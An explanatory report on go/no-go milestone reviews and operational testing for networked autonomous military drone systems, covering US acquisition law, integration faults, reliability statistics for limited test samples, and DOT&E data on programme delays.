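# Go/No-Go Reviews and Integration Testing Before Fielding Networked Autonomous Military Systems

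## How a fielding gate works

A fielding gate is a formal review that a weapon system must pass before an armed force buys it in quantity or gives it to units. An official considers the findings of engineers, testers and cost analysts, then decides go, no-go, or go with conditions. Armed forces have used such reviews for decades on aircraft, ships and radios. Many of the systems now coming up for review are networks of drones, sensors, radios and command software. Separate firms build the parts, which provide the intended capability only when they work together. Engineers call this a system of systems. Some of the software also acts without waiting for an operator's command. Most of the public record on these reviews is American. Britain's Ministry of Defence also uses staged approvals, but it has no counterpart to the Pentagon's published annual test reports.

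The US Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) makes one official, the "milestone decision authority", the sole and final judge of whether a programme may enter its next phase. This document, Instruction 5000.85, covers the standard process for acquiring large weapons. For some of the costliest programmes, the official is the Pentagon's acquisition chief; for most, it is a service's own acquisition executive or someone more junior. Boards and staff advise, and a signed memorandum records the decision.

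Under the instruction, the review must determine whether the programme is ready and whether the next phase is a sound investment. A decision authority may buy a system with known faults because the one it replaces is worse, or reject a good one because the money has gone elsewhere. A go decision is therefore weaker evidence that a system works than it appears.

A go decision releases money and lets the programme office sign contracts for the next phase. After a no-go, the programme either returns to development with a new plan or ends. A go with conditions usually means a smaller purchase than the programme wanted, or limits on where and how troops may use the system, along with a list of faults to fix and a date for returning with proof of the fixes. Conditions are hard to enforce because by that date a factory is running and units have trained on the equipment, which makes stopping much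 more expensive than it was at the review.

Business schools teach this pattern under the name "stage-gate model", which the management scholar Robert Cooper popularised in the 1980s and 1990s for commercial product development. At the end of each stage, managers compare a fixed set of results with criteria they wrote beforehand, then continue, kill, hold or redo the project. Late stages cost more than early ones, so a firm should reduce its uncertainty before its spending rises. The Pentagon used this pattern earlier, through a review council that Deputy Secretary David Packard set up in 1969.

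The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, turned the idea into a yardstick for weapons. It studied commercial firms and derived three "knowledge points":

- When full development starts, the critical technologies should be mature. GAO's usual test was level 7 on the nine-step technology readiness scale (TRL), meaning a prototype that has worked in a realistic environment. Level 6 requires only a relevant one.
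- About midway through development the design should be stable, with at least 90 per cent of the engineering drawings ready for release to the factory.
- At the start of production the manufacturing process should be under statistical control, and a production-like prototype should have worked in its intended setting.

GAO has since moved towards a less linear process. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) contrasts fixed requirements and sequential milestones with the repeated cycles of design, test and user feedback that leading companies use to reach a first usable product and then improve it. But GAO still calls for mature technology at the start. It found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's rapid route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies.

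### One drone system through the sequence

This section follows an imaginary system from design to delivery to a battalion. An army wants eight reconnaissance drones for each battalion, two ground stations to control them, and a radio network that passes target positions to an artillery command post. The drones divide the search area among themselves.

The programme office first writes a test and evaluation master plan. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the plan sets out the objectives of each test phase, the criteria for entering and leaving it, and the data required for each programme decision. If the plan doesn't state in advance that Milestone C requires a test with all eight drones in the air, the programme will probably reach that milestone with data from only two.

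At the preliminary design review, engineers show that the proposed design could meet the requirements. They allocate the requirements to components, specifying how far the radio must reach, how old a position report may be when it arrives, and which computer merges reports from different drones. The results inform Milestone B, which, as the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* explains, formally starts the programme and begins detailed engineering. Congress once passed a law tying a go/no-go review to this design stage for the Army's Future Combat Systems, a planned family of networked vehicles, drones and sensors. Drones that could select and attack targets by themselves might also need separate senior approval under DoD Directive 3000.09, which requires it for certain autonomous weapons.

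The critical design review takes place when the detailed design (drawings, software structure and message formats) is ready. It produces a controlled configuration, which the contractor uses to build the test drones and the testers use to write their procedures. The design can still change afterwards, but each change reopens questions that were considered settled.

The developer or the programme office then runs developmental testing. Testers might check whether a drone stays up for 90 minutes, whether the radio reaches 15 kilometres and whether the detection software finds a truck at the specified range. The tests produce measurements against the specification, an early estimate of reliability and a list of faults. The programme office uses these to decide whether the system is fit for soldiers to try.

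Then, in a limited user test, an ordinary platoon or company uses the prototypes on realistic missions for perhaps a week or two, without an engineer beside the operators. This test provides the first good evidence of crew workload and of what soldiers do when the screen shows something the manual does not cover. The decision authority for Milestone C receives the test report along with the developmental test results.

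A go decision at Milestone C lets the programme enter production, usually at a low rate. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* gives low-rate production three purposes: to supply production-standard articles for operational tests, to establish a production base, and to allow an orderly increase to the full rate once operational testing succeeds. The army therefore buys some of the drones to test before deciding whether to buy the rest. Prototypes are unsuitable for these tests because factory production can introduce faults that a hand-built drone lacks, and a hand-built drone can have faults that factory production removes.

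Initial operational test and evaluation (IOT&E) is the main test. An ordinary unit takes drones from low-rate production into the field and tries to do the job the army wants them for, against an opposing force that moves, hides and jams. The decision authority then considers the test report, along with factory data, cost and support arrangements, when deciding whether to approve full-rate production. A go decision commits most of the money. Testing continues afterwards because the software will change. After each change, testers should run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether the change broke something.

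### The statute and the verdict

Congress wrote the link between IOT&E and full production into law in steps. According to the National Academies, in 1971 it required the Pentagon to report operational test results, and the department told the services to assign those tests to commands independent of both developers and users. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose director the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The rule linking production to testing dates from 1989. The U.S. Code shows that it was section 2399 of Title 10 until it was renumbered as section 4171.

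The current text, which PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces as of September 22, 2026, says that a major weapon programme may not proceed beyond low-rate production until its IOT&E is complete. The final decision to go further must also wait until DOT&E has sent its report to the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defence committees have received it. Several provisions protect the test itself:

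- Operational testing of a major programme cannot start until DOT&E has approved the plan in writing, including the funding.
- DOT&E decides how many articles of a major system the programme must buy for testing.
- The contractor's employees may take part only in roles that they would also fill in combat.
- An assessment that rests exclusively on computer models, simulation or programme documents does not count.

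The report must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. AcqNotes' *Evaluation of Operational Effectiveness* defines effectiveness as the degree to which representative users accomplish the mission in the expected environment, taking account of tactics, organisation and threat. Suitability is whether a unit can operate and support the system, given how often it breaks, how long repairs take, and how much training and transport it needs. DOT&E also judges survivability, which for a crewed vehicle is largely about protecting the people inside and for a drone is more about withstanding jamming, cyberattack and attempts to shoot it down.

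These verdicts can differ. In a recent report quoted by FlightGlobal, DOT&E found that the Navy's mid-band jamming pod performed as well as the older pod, and sometimes better, but called it "currently not suitable" for operational missions, mainly because of poor reliability. Our drone system could get the same mixed result if it found every truck but needed a new motor after every third flight.

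The law does not require any action after an unfavourable report. Section 4171 requires only a completed test and a delivered report. DOT&E can stop a test by refusing to approve the plan, but it cannot stop production. Refusals are rare. DOT&E's *FY17 Activity Summary* lists 31 master plans and 95 operational test plans that the office approved in fiscal 2017, and one of each that it disapproved. DOT&E can influence the production decision because Congress, which controls the money, receives exactly the same report as the Secretary. That influence extends only to programmes that DOT&E oversees. It oversaw the operational testing of 302 programmes in fiscal 2017. By fiscal 2025, after staff cuts and a change of policy, the number had fallen to 173, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

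The statute limits how many systems a service may buy before IOT&E, but not when troops may start using those it has already bought. Drones from low-rate production can therefore be used in combat before IOT&E. When a service decides to do this, DOT&E must report as soon as practicable. Of the 17 reports that DOT&E prepared for Congress and the Secretary in fiscal 2017, five were on early fielding and only one was on an IOT&E, which was for an accounting system. More recently, FlightGlobal reports that DOT&E expects the IOT&E of the Navy's new radar-hunting missile only after the missile reaches initial operational capability, planned for early fiscal 2027, although just one of three test shots in fiscal 2025 succeeded.

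### Why integration gets its own tests

The drone, the ground station, the radio and the command post can each meet their specifications and still fail when they operate together. A hypothetical system with eight drones, two ground stations and one command post has eleven nodes and 55 possible pairs. Testing every pair would still miss faults that appear only when all eleven nodes are busy.

A drone spots a truck moving at 15 metres per second and sends its position. The message waits four seconds in a queue, but the ground station treats the position as current. By then the truck is 60 metres from the reported position. The artillery will miss because of this timing error, even though the drone measured the position correctly and the radio delivered the message.

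Drones that meet their specification can still produce conflicting tracks. If the specification allows each drone a position error of 25 metres, two drones with errors in opposite directions can report the same truck at positions 50 metres apart. Command-post software that merges only reports within 40 metres of each other will then show two trucks, and after the first is destroyed, a commander may look for the second.

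*Load.* The radio channel carries 100 messages a second. Each drone sends ten and resends any that get lost. When jamming destroys a quarter of the messages, one drone needs about 13 transmissions a second, which the channel can easily carry. Eight drones need 80 ÷ 0.75, or about 107, which exceeds its capacity. The queue then grows for as long as the jamming lasts, and the position reports arrive later and later, which brings back the timing fault in a worse form.

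Operator confusion can arise when a soldier who manages one drone well is given four. If a low battery, a lost link and a possible target all produce the same amber light, he may clear the alerts in a batch and miss the target.

None of these faults would take long to fix, but they are hard to find, and finding them requires running the parts together under stress. Drones that coordinate among themselves add a further problem, because each one's behaviour depends on its information about the others. Two drones with stale information may both search the same valley and leave the next one unsearched, even though both followed their rules.

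Integration testing usually proceeds in stages. Programmers first check each interface against a simulated partner. A laboratory then connects the real hardware and injects delays, lost messages and false data, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. Later, a few live drones fly while a computer generates the traffic of the rest, and finally the whole unit goes into the field. *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020) recommends automated testing for single software units, for interfaces and for integration. Automation makes particular sense for networks because a change to one part can upset any of the others, so the team will want to repeat the whole set of tests overnight. But the early stages can miss faults because a simulated partner behaves as its programmers assumed the real one would, and a wrong assumption is the sort of fault the test is supposed to find.

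The problem is institutional as well as technical, because the drone may belong to one programme, the radio to a second and the command software to a third, each with its own schedule and gate. The drone could pass Milestone C with last year's version of the command software, and units might then receive a version that nobody has tested with the drone. GAO notes that the Pentagon still manages its weapon investments programme by programme, while the department's Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025 sets out a shift towards suites of capability that cut across platforms. Until that shift happens, a fault in how two programmes' systems work together can pass both gates with nobody responsible for it.

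### Lawful ways round the sequence

A programme can avoid much of this sequence without breaking any rule. The rules are also changing. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists an April 2026 change to the parent instruction, 5000.02, but none after November 2021 to instruction 5000.85, which covers the standard route. For operational testing, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) has replaced the older policy, and DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* lists a companion manual on AI-enabled autonomous systems. DOT&E promises in its *2025 Annual Report* to overhaul test policy and manuals again.

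| Route | Time limit | What changes at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent capability acquisition | Under 2 years | An urgent need in the field starts the work. Short tests replace the full sequence, and a later review decides the item's future. |
| Rapid prototyping | Up to 5 years | No Milestone A, B or C. A prototype has to work in an operational demonstration. |
| Rapid fielding | Up to 5 years | No Milestone A, B or C. The service produces proven technology with little further development. |
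| Software pathway | First release within about 1 year | Many small releases, each with its own tests and user feedback. |
| Alternative test pathway (law of December 2025) | None in the statute | No IOT&E. DOT&E evaluates test data throughout the programme. |
| Conditional release (Army) | Until the Army corrects the faults | Units receive equipment with known shortfalls, written restrictions and a plan for correction. |

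The two rapid routes form what the Pentagon calls the middle tier of acquisition. Congress excluded middle-tier programmes from the legal definition of a major defense acquisition programme, so the production bar in section 4171 does not apply to them while they remain in that tier, however large they are. GAO's July 2026 assessment counted 23 of the most expensive programmes in the tier, with planned spending of at least $49 billion.

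The alternative test pathway goes further. It can lift the IOT&E requirement from programmes that the statute would otherwise cover, and it also exempts them from the master plan. The service must still write a single strategy for developmental and operational testing and give DOT&E unrestricted access to the raw data, but DOT&E may not require a particular test or advance approval of plans. The pathway covers programmes that the Secretary designates, as well as those "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after December 18, 2025. A networked drone programme starting now might well qualify, depending on how the department interprets "covered hardware". The law gave the Secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to issue guidance.

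Rapid acquisition suits a single drone better than a network of drones. According to GAO, the department acknowledges in its own strategy that the middle tier is not designed for integrated capabilities and system-of-systems architectures. The department also notes there that it has no fully resourced way to build, test and deliver a "kill chain", the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, within 24 months of a request from the field.

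## What a limited number of tests can prove

Whichever route a programme takes, an official has to judge thousands of future missions from a few dozen test missions. In the earlier example of the army with eight reconnaissance drones, soldiers have flown 60 test missions, and all succeeded.

### Sixty missions without a failure

Suppose every mission has the same probability of success, R, regardless of how the others went. The chance that n missions in a row succeed is then Rⁿ. If R is 95 per cent, the chance of 60 successes in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. Sixty missions without a failure are therefore decent evidence that R is at least 95 per cent, because a less reliable system would very probably have failed at least once.

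Statisticians put a number on that "very probably" and call it the confidence, C. To show a success probability of R at confidence C, testers need enough missions for a system no better than R to fail at least once with probability C. That means 1 − Rⁿ must be at least C. Solved for the number of missions, this gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 99 per cent success at 95 per cent confidence, the top line is ln(0.05), or −2.996, and the bottom line is ln(0.99), or −0.01005. The answer is 299 missions. For 99.9 per cent success it is 2,995. There is a shortcut at 95 per cent confidence: n clean trials rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n, which for 60 missions is 5 per cent. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 contains the same rule for distance driven, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. Small samples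 do badly under it. Even if all three test shots of the Navy's radar-hunting missile had succeeded, they would have shown a success probability of only 37 per cent.

The confidence figure means that a system that falls short of the required success rate would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the system is good enough, though people often read it that way. Under a rule of no failures, some good systems will also fail the test. A system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 60 missions. If the army allows one failure, it needs 473 missions instead of 299 to claim a 99 per cent success rate.

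The same arithmetic shows which faults the gate will catch.

| How often the fault strikes | Chance that 60 test missions miss it | Chance that it appears in 1,000 later missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mission in 20 | 5% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 55% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 500 | 89% | 86% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 99% | 18% |

The tests have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs in 1 mission in 20. They will probably miss a fault that occurs in 1 mission in 500, which units will then probably meet in service. The army would need to run 1,497 test missions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that fault at least once.

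A complex system may contain many such faults. If it has 25, each causing one mission in 500 to fail, the army should expect about three failures in its 60 missions. Fixing three of these faults would reduce the failure rate only from 4.9 to 4.3 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found this law of diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

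Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program and sees it run for t hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without one. By the same reasoning, after 60 missions without a failure, there is an even chance that the next 60 will all succeed, but only about a 6 per cent chance that the next 1,000 will.

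Showing by testing alone that failures are extremely rare would take impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock. Estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the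 same 100 cars.

Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly" and asked why it assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. An army faces the same difficulty, since it gets a large fleet only after the system passes the go/no-go review.

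Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because armed forces accept more risk from faults in their own systems in return for protection from the enemy. An army that accepts a 90 per cent mission success rate needs 29 missions without a failure to demonstrate it. But the same army might tolerate an attack on its own troops no more than once in 10,000 missions, and demonstrating that would take 29,956 missions without such an attack. A test of reasonable size can therefore show whether the system usually works but still tell the army very little about its worst failures.

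### Why networks need more, and how testers economise

A network of n nodes has n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each node can pair with n−1 others and this counts every pair twice. The drone system's eleven nodes make 55 pairs. A network of 30 nodes, the size of one the Army tested for Future Combat Systems, has 435. Suppose each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance per mission of an error that spoils the mission, independent of the other pairs. The eleven-node network would then complete about 95 per cent of its missions, and the 30-node network about 65 per cent.

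Load, timing and the order of messages add many more cases. Reports from eight drones can reach a ground station in 40,320 different orders, and delays vary continuously, so nobody can list all the cases. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. Drones that keep redividing a search area among themselves meet neither condition.

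Testers can learn more from 60 missions by running a designed experiment, in which they vary several conditions at once in a balanced pattern. Half of the missions have jamming, half take place at night, and half use all eight drones, with each half containing an equal share of the other conditions. All 60 missions then provide evidence about both jamming and darkness, whereas testing one condition at a time would need a separate batch for each. Measuring quantities instead of scoring missions pass or fail also helps. If the delay of position reports typically varies by two seconds from mission to mission, comparing 30 jammed missions with 30 others has about an 80 per cent chance of revealing a 1.5-second rise in the average. Testers could then see the channel filling up before it made any mission fail.

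Combinatorial testing is another way to reduce the number of tests. Testers choose missions so that every pair of settings, or every group of three, occurs at least once. Ten conditions with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen missions cover every pair and twelve cover every group of three.

The overloaded radio channel fails only when all eight drones transmit during heavy jamming. In ordinary training, soldiers might launch all eight on one mission in ten and meet heavy jamming on one in 50. If those conditions occur independently, they coincide on one mission in 500, and 60 ordinary missions would have an 89 per cent chance of missing the fault. A test plan that covers every pair of conditions would find it on the first mission that combines these two.

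This works only if someone listed jamming and the number of drones among the conditions. It also assumes that the fault needs no more than two or three conditions together, and that it appears whenever they coincide. Testing a combination once would usually miss a fault that appears in one of every 20 such missions. Once testers choose conditions deliberately, their missions are no longer a random sample of what units will meet, so the 3/n rule no longer gives the failure rate in service. The army might split its 60 missions between finding faults and estimating the failure rate, but that would leave few for each.

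### Assumptions that learned components strain

A learned component gets its behaviour from training, and often nobody can predict which inputs it will get wrong. The zero-failure formula applies to it as to any other software, if the formula's assumptions hold.

*Test conditions must resemble use.* A program has no reliability apart from the environment in which it runs, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, and they knew of no way to carry a figure over from one environment to another. There is at least a limit on how wrong such a figure can be:

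failure probability in use ≤ failure probability in test + d

Here d is the total variation distance between test and use, which is the largest difference between the probability of any set of conditions in the tests and its probability in service. The conditions under which the system fails are one such set, so the probability of failure can be at most d higher in service than in the tests. If a system fails in 1 per cent of tests and d is 0.10, it may fail in up to 11 per cent of real missions.

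Suppose that heavy jamming affects 2 per cent of test missions and 12 per cent of missions in service, with everything else the same. The distance between test and service conditions is then 0.10. If the system fails on half of its jammed missions and on no others, its failure rate rises from 1 per cent in testing to 6 per cent in service. The upper limit is 11 per cent, the test failure rate plus the distance, because it allows for the worst case, in which the system fails on all the extra jammed missions. If the system instead completes sixty test missions without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate under test conditions is about 5 per cent, and the same distance raises that limit to about 15 per cent in service.

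Nobody can measure d for a war that has not started. If a kind of camouflage appears in none of the tests, d increases by the full frequency with which it will appear in the war. An engineer can sometimes read hand-written rules and explain why a new condition will make no difference. A learned detector has much less logic that an engineer can read, and it may react to a change of background that no soldier would notice.

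Some researchers have recently tried to discount old evidence instead of keeping or discarding all of it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a self-driving car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. They used the most pessimistic starting beliefs consistent with what the assessor was prepared to assert. In their worked example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter could replace only about 120 in summer. Even that figure assumed 90 per cent confidence that summer was no more dangerous, which they based on a fall in the share of adverse scenarios from 14 to 9 per cent. An army could hardly be as confident that a battlefield was no more dangerous than its own test range.

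*Failures must be independent.* Eight drones on 60 missions make 480 drone flights. If all succeeded and were independent, they would show a success rate of at least 99.4 per cent per flight. But the eight drones carry copies of the same model and fly in the same conditions against the same decoys, so a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. In the extreme case, where all eight always succeed or fail together, the 480 flights provide no more information than 60 independent flights. With a correlation of 0.5 between drones on the same mission, the 480 flights provide about as much information as 107 independent flights.

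Shared faults also reduce the benefit of redundancy. Suppose four drones search the same valley, and each has a one in ten chance of missing a camouflaged truck. All four will miss it one time in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but may miss it one time in ten if they share a blind spot for that camouflage.

Engineers once hoped that separate programming teams would solve this problem by making different mistakes. In the best-known test of this idea, described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that this happens partly because some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never meet tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Copies of a single trained model are much less independent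 because their parameters are identical, so only differences in viewpoint and sensor readings can make them disagree.

Tests of feasible length also cannot establish that software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the testers would assume independence and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

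The missions' results may also depend on one another, especially if the same company flies all 60 in a fortnight on one desert range. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic reliability claims.

*The version must stay fixed.* If engineers retrain the detector after mission 40, only the last 20 missions cover the version that units will receive. Twenty clean missions show a success probability of 86 per cent, down from 95 for all 60. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested.

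Most updates that fix a known fault help, but Littlewood and Strigini observed that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and that confidence in a new fix seems to come only from running the software for a long time without a failure. Retraining is harder to contain than an ordinary repair because it can change the model's outputs on inputs unrelated to the original fault. A programme that releases a new model every month never collects much evidence about any of them, so it needs regression tests that are inexpensive to repeat.

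*The opponent must not adapt.* An enemy will study the drones. Once he notices that jamming does the most harm when all eight are flying, he can jam every mission. The overload then occurs on one mission in ten instead of one in 500, although neither the software nor the soldiers' habits have changed. The distance formula is no help here, because going from jamming on 2 per cent of missions to jamming on all of them makes d equal to 0.98. A good test includes an opposing force that tries to win, but that force has a few weeks to find the weak points, while an enemy with captured drones may have years.

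### Simulation, prior evidence and stress tests

Developers have three main ways of dealing with these numbers, and simulation is the most popular. By 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulators. A simulator can fly the drone network repeatedly through the night with a different pattern of jamming each time, and when a simulated flight reveals a failure, soldiers can check it in the field.

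A clean record in simulation proves less than one in the field. Suppose the drone system passes 10,000 simulated missions. That result limits its failure rate in the simulator to about 0.03 per cent, but the real failure rate can exceed that figure by as much as the share of missions that the system passes in the simulator and would fail in the field. To estimate that share, the army can rerun its 60 field missions in the simulator and compare the results. Even if all 60 agree, the share could still be 5 per cent, so the limit on the real failure rate is about 5 per cent, the same as without the simulator.

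To draw stronger conclusions, the army needs an independent reason to trust the simulator. Well-understood physics may provide one for flight or radio range, but there is much less reason to trust a simulation of how a learned detector responds to artificial images of mud, smoke and netting, or of what an enemy will try. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) found that the field still lacks rigorous methods for measuring a simulator's fidelity and using that measurement to quantify risk. The arithmetic supports the American rule against basing operational assessments on simulation alone.

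A more serious answer is to use prior evidence, since developers have some grounds for confidence in a weapon or car before testing begins. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, recalculated Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with earlier beliefs. An assessor who was already 90 per cent sure that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, while one who was only 10 per cent sure would need 476 million.

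Their formula gives a similar spread for the drones. To claim 99 per cent success, the army needs 83 missions without a failure if it begins 90 per cent sure that failures are rarer than one in 1,000, and 569 if it begins 10 per cent sure. The classical answer was 299, though confidence means something different in the classical method.

Much therefore depends on whether the army has good evidence for its 90 per cent. A good track record alone is weak evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a development method that has succeeded in all five of its previous uses has a six in seven chance of succeeding again, provided the new product is similar to the old ones. For conventional software, engineers can add evidence from proofs and design reviews. Zhao and colleagues conceded in 2020 that learned software lacks comparable proofs of correct design, and suggested placing it under a simple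 safety monitor that engineers can verify by ordinary means. This is reasonable for a car, which can usually stop, and for a drone that can fly home when its position data make no sense. It is less useful when a detector misidentifies a tractor as a truck with high confidence, because a simple monitor cannot tell the two apart either.

The 2020 calculations also estimate how much driving a new version would need after the first had completed 69 million clean miles. An assessor who was certain that the new version was no worse would need no further driving. At 99 per cent certainty he would need about 19 million more miles, and at 80 per cent about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed. The last figure is so high because the first version came with strong evidence that it met a demanding goal, while the second has only the claim that it is probably no worse.

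A third answer is stress testing, in which testers go straight to the conditions that seem most likely to break the system. This is surely right for a short trial of a network, as the overloaded channel shows, but the evidence for stress testing in general is more mixed. Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared tests that target difficult scenarios with tests that sample ordinary driving and found that neither always does better. Targeted tests may uncover faults that cause failures so rarely that removing them barely affects safety. An old study of large IBM systems classed over 60 per cent of the faults as "5,000-year bugs", each expected to cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. (Littlewood and Strigini put the share in large systems at about a third.) The 2025 comparison also found that targeted testing has no sound rule for when to stop and does not produce an estimate of the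 remaining risk.

An enemy will look for obscure faults and trigger them on purpose. So although a car maker can ignore a combination of conditions that arises by chance once in 5,000 years, an army can ignore it only if nobody else can bring it about.

Stress tests can still support an estimate of the overall failure rate if testers report results separately for each condition. Suppose the system fails on six of 30 jammed missions and on none of 30 others. The best estimate of the overall failure rate is then 0.4 per cent if units expect jamming on 2 per cent of missions, and 20 per cent if they expect it on every mission. A decision authority who sees only the combined result, 54 successes in 60 missions, cannot calculate either estimate.

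The type of failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. They showed that logs that count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. If a drone's test report gives only the number of wrong detections, a reader can't tell whether the drone mistook an empty field for a truck, which would waste a shell, or mistook an ambulance for a truck, which may kill the people inside.

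## What surveys of many programmes say about delay

Sixty test missions will usually expose a system's common faults, and an army that finds one has to decide whether to wait for the repair. If it waits, the programme misses its date, and people tend to blame the test. Much of the evidence on whether that blame is fair comes from DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), a briefing on what delayed each of 115 American programmes.

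### How DOT&E counted the causes

In April 2014 DOT&E had 320 programmes on its oversight list. Its analysts selected those that had slipped by six months or more and had a full-rate production decision after 2000, except a few whose case studies would have been secret. This left 43 programmes from the Navy, 35 from the Army, 29 from the Air Force and eight from other agencies. The delays ran from six months to 15 years, although two entries in the tables show five months. Twelve of the programmes were cancelled.

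"Late" usually means that the full-rate decision slipped. For some programmes, DOT&E instead used the date of initial operational capability, when the first units can use the system, and for some satellites, the first launch.

The analysts then marked which of five causes had contributed to each delay. Problems in test conduct included a missing target ship or faulty instruments. Faults in the weapon itself fell under two separate causes, depending on whether testers found them in developmental or operational testing. Programmatic problems involved funding, scheduling or management. The fifth cause covered manufacturing, software development and integration.

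| Contributor to the delay | Programmes, out of 115 |
|---|---|
| Performance problem found in developmental testing | 70 |
| Performance problem found in operational testing | 49 |
| Performance problem found in either | 87 |
| Programmatic | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software development and integration | 61 |
| Test conduct | 26 |

Of the 87 programmes, 38 had problems in developmental testing only, 17 in operational testing only and 32 in both. DOT&E concluded that performance problems discovered in testing were the most common contributor to delay, and that it is a mistake to blame the testing itself. All 26 programmes that had trouble running their tests also had at least one other cause of delay.

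The ranking depends on adding two of the five causes. If those two are counted separately, programmatic problems come first with 72, just ahead of developmental testing with 70. Adding them is reasonable, since in both cases the fault lay in the weapon, but the same data would support a briefing on how often poor management and unstable funding delay weapons.

Cost overruns show the same pattern. Thirty-four of the programmes had breached the upper limit in the Nunn-McCurdy law, meaning that their unit cost had grown by at least 25 per cent over the current estimate or 50 per cent over the original one. Programmatic problems affected 28 of those 34, or 82 per cent, compared with 54 per cent of the rest. Manufacturing, software and integration problems affected 68 per cent of the programmes in breach and 47 per cent of the others.

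Test conduct contributed to delays most often in the Navy, where it was a factor in 16 of 43, compared with 10 of 72 in all the other services and agencies combined. Naval tests need ships, crews and realistic targets, and often one of these was unavailable.

### Four networked systems

DOT&E updated the study in 2017. The appendix, DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), is labelled "draft final". For each programme, it lists an early schedule above a later one and measures the gap between the date first planned for a decision and the date officials made it or then expected to make it. The Rifleman Radio's early schedule dates from October 2008 and its later one from December 2016.

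| System | Purpose | Delay | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifleman Radio | Handheld voice and data radio for platoons | Over 8 years | Programmatic, both kinds of testing |
| Manpack Radio | Two-channel radio for vehicles and soldiers on foot | Over 6 years | Programmatic, both kinds of testing |
| WIN-T Increment 2 | High-capacity network for units on the move | Over 4 years | Programmatic, operational testing, test conduct |
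| THAAD | Defence against ballistic missiles | 10 years | All five |

In a limited user test in fiscal 2009, the Rifleman Radio had an unstable network and poor voice range and reliability. The Army tested the repairs in fiscal 2011, and the radio then passed Milestone C and entered low-rate production. At initial operational test and evaluation (IOT&E) a year later, it had improved, but testers still found poor reliability, inadequate training and poor integration with the software that manages the radio network. The Pentagon withheld approval for full-rate production and decided to hold a competition among radios that firms had already developed. In fiscal 2016 the Army also changed the requirement and moved the full-rate decision to fiscal 2019.

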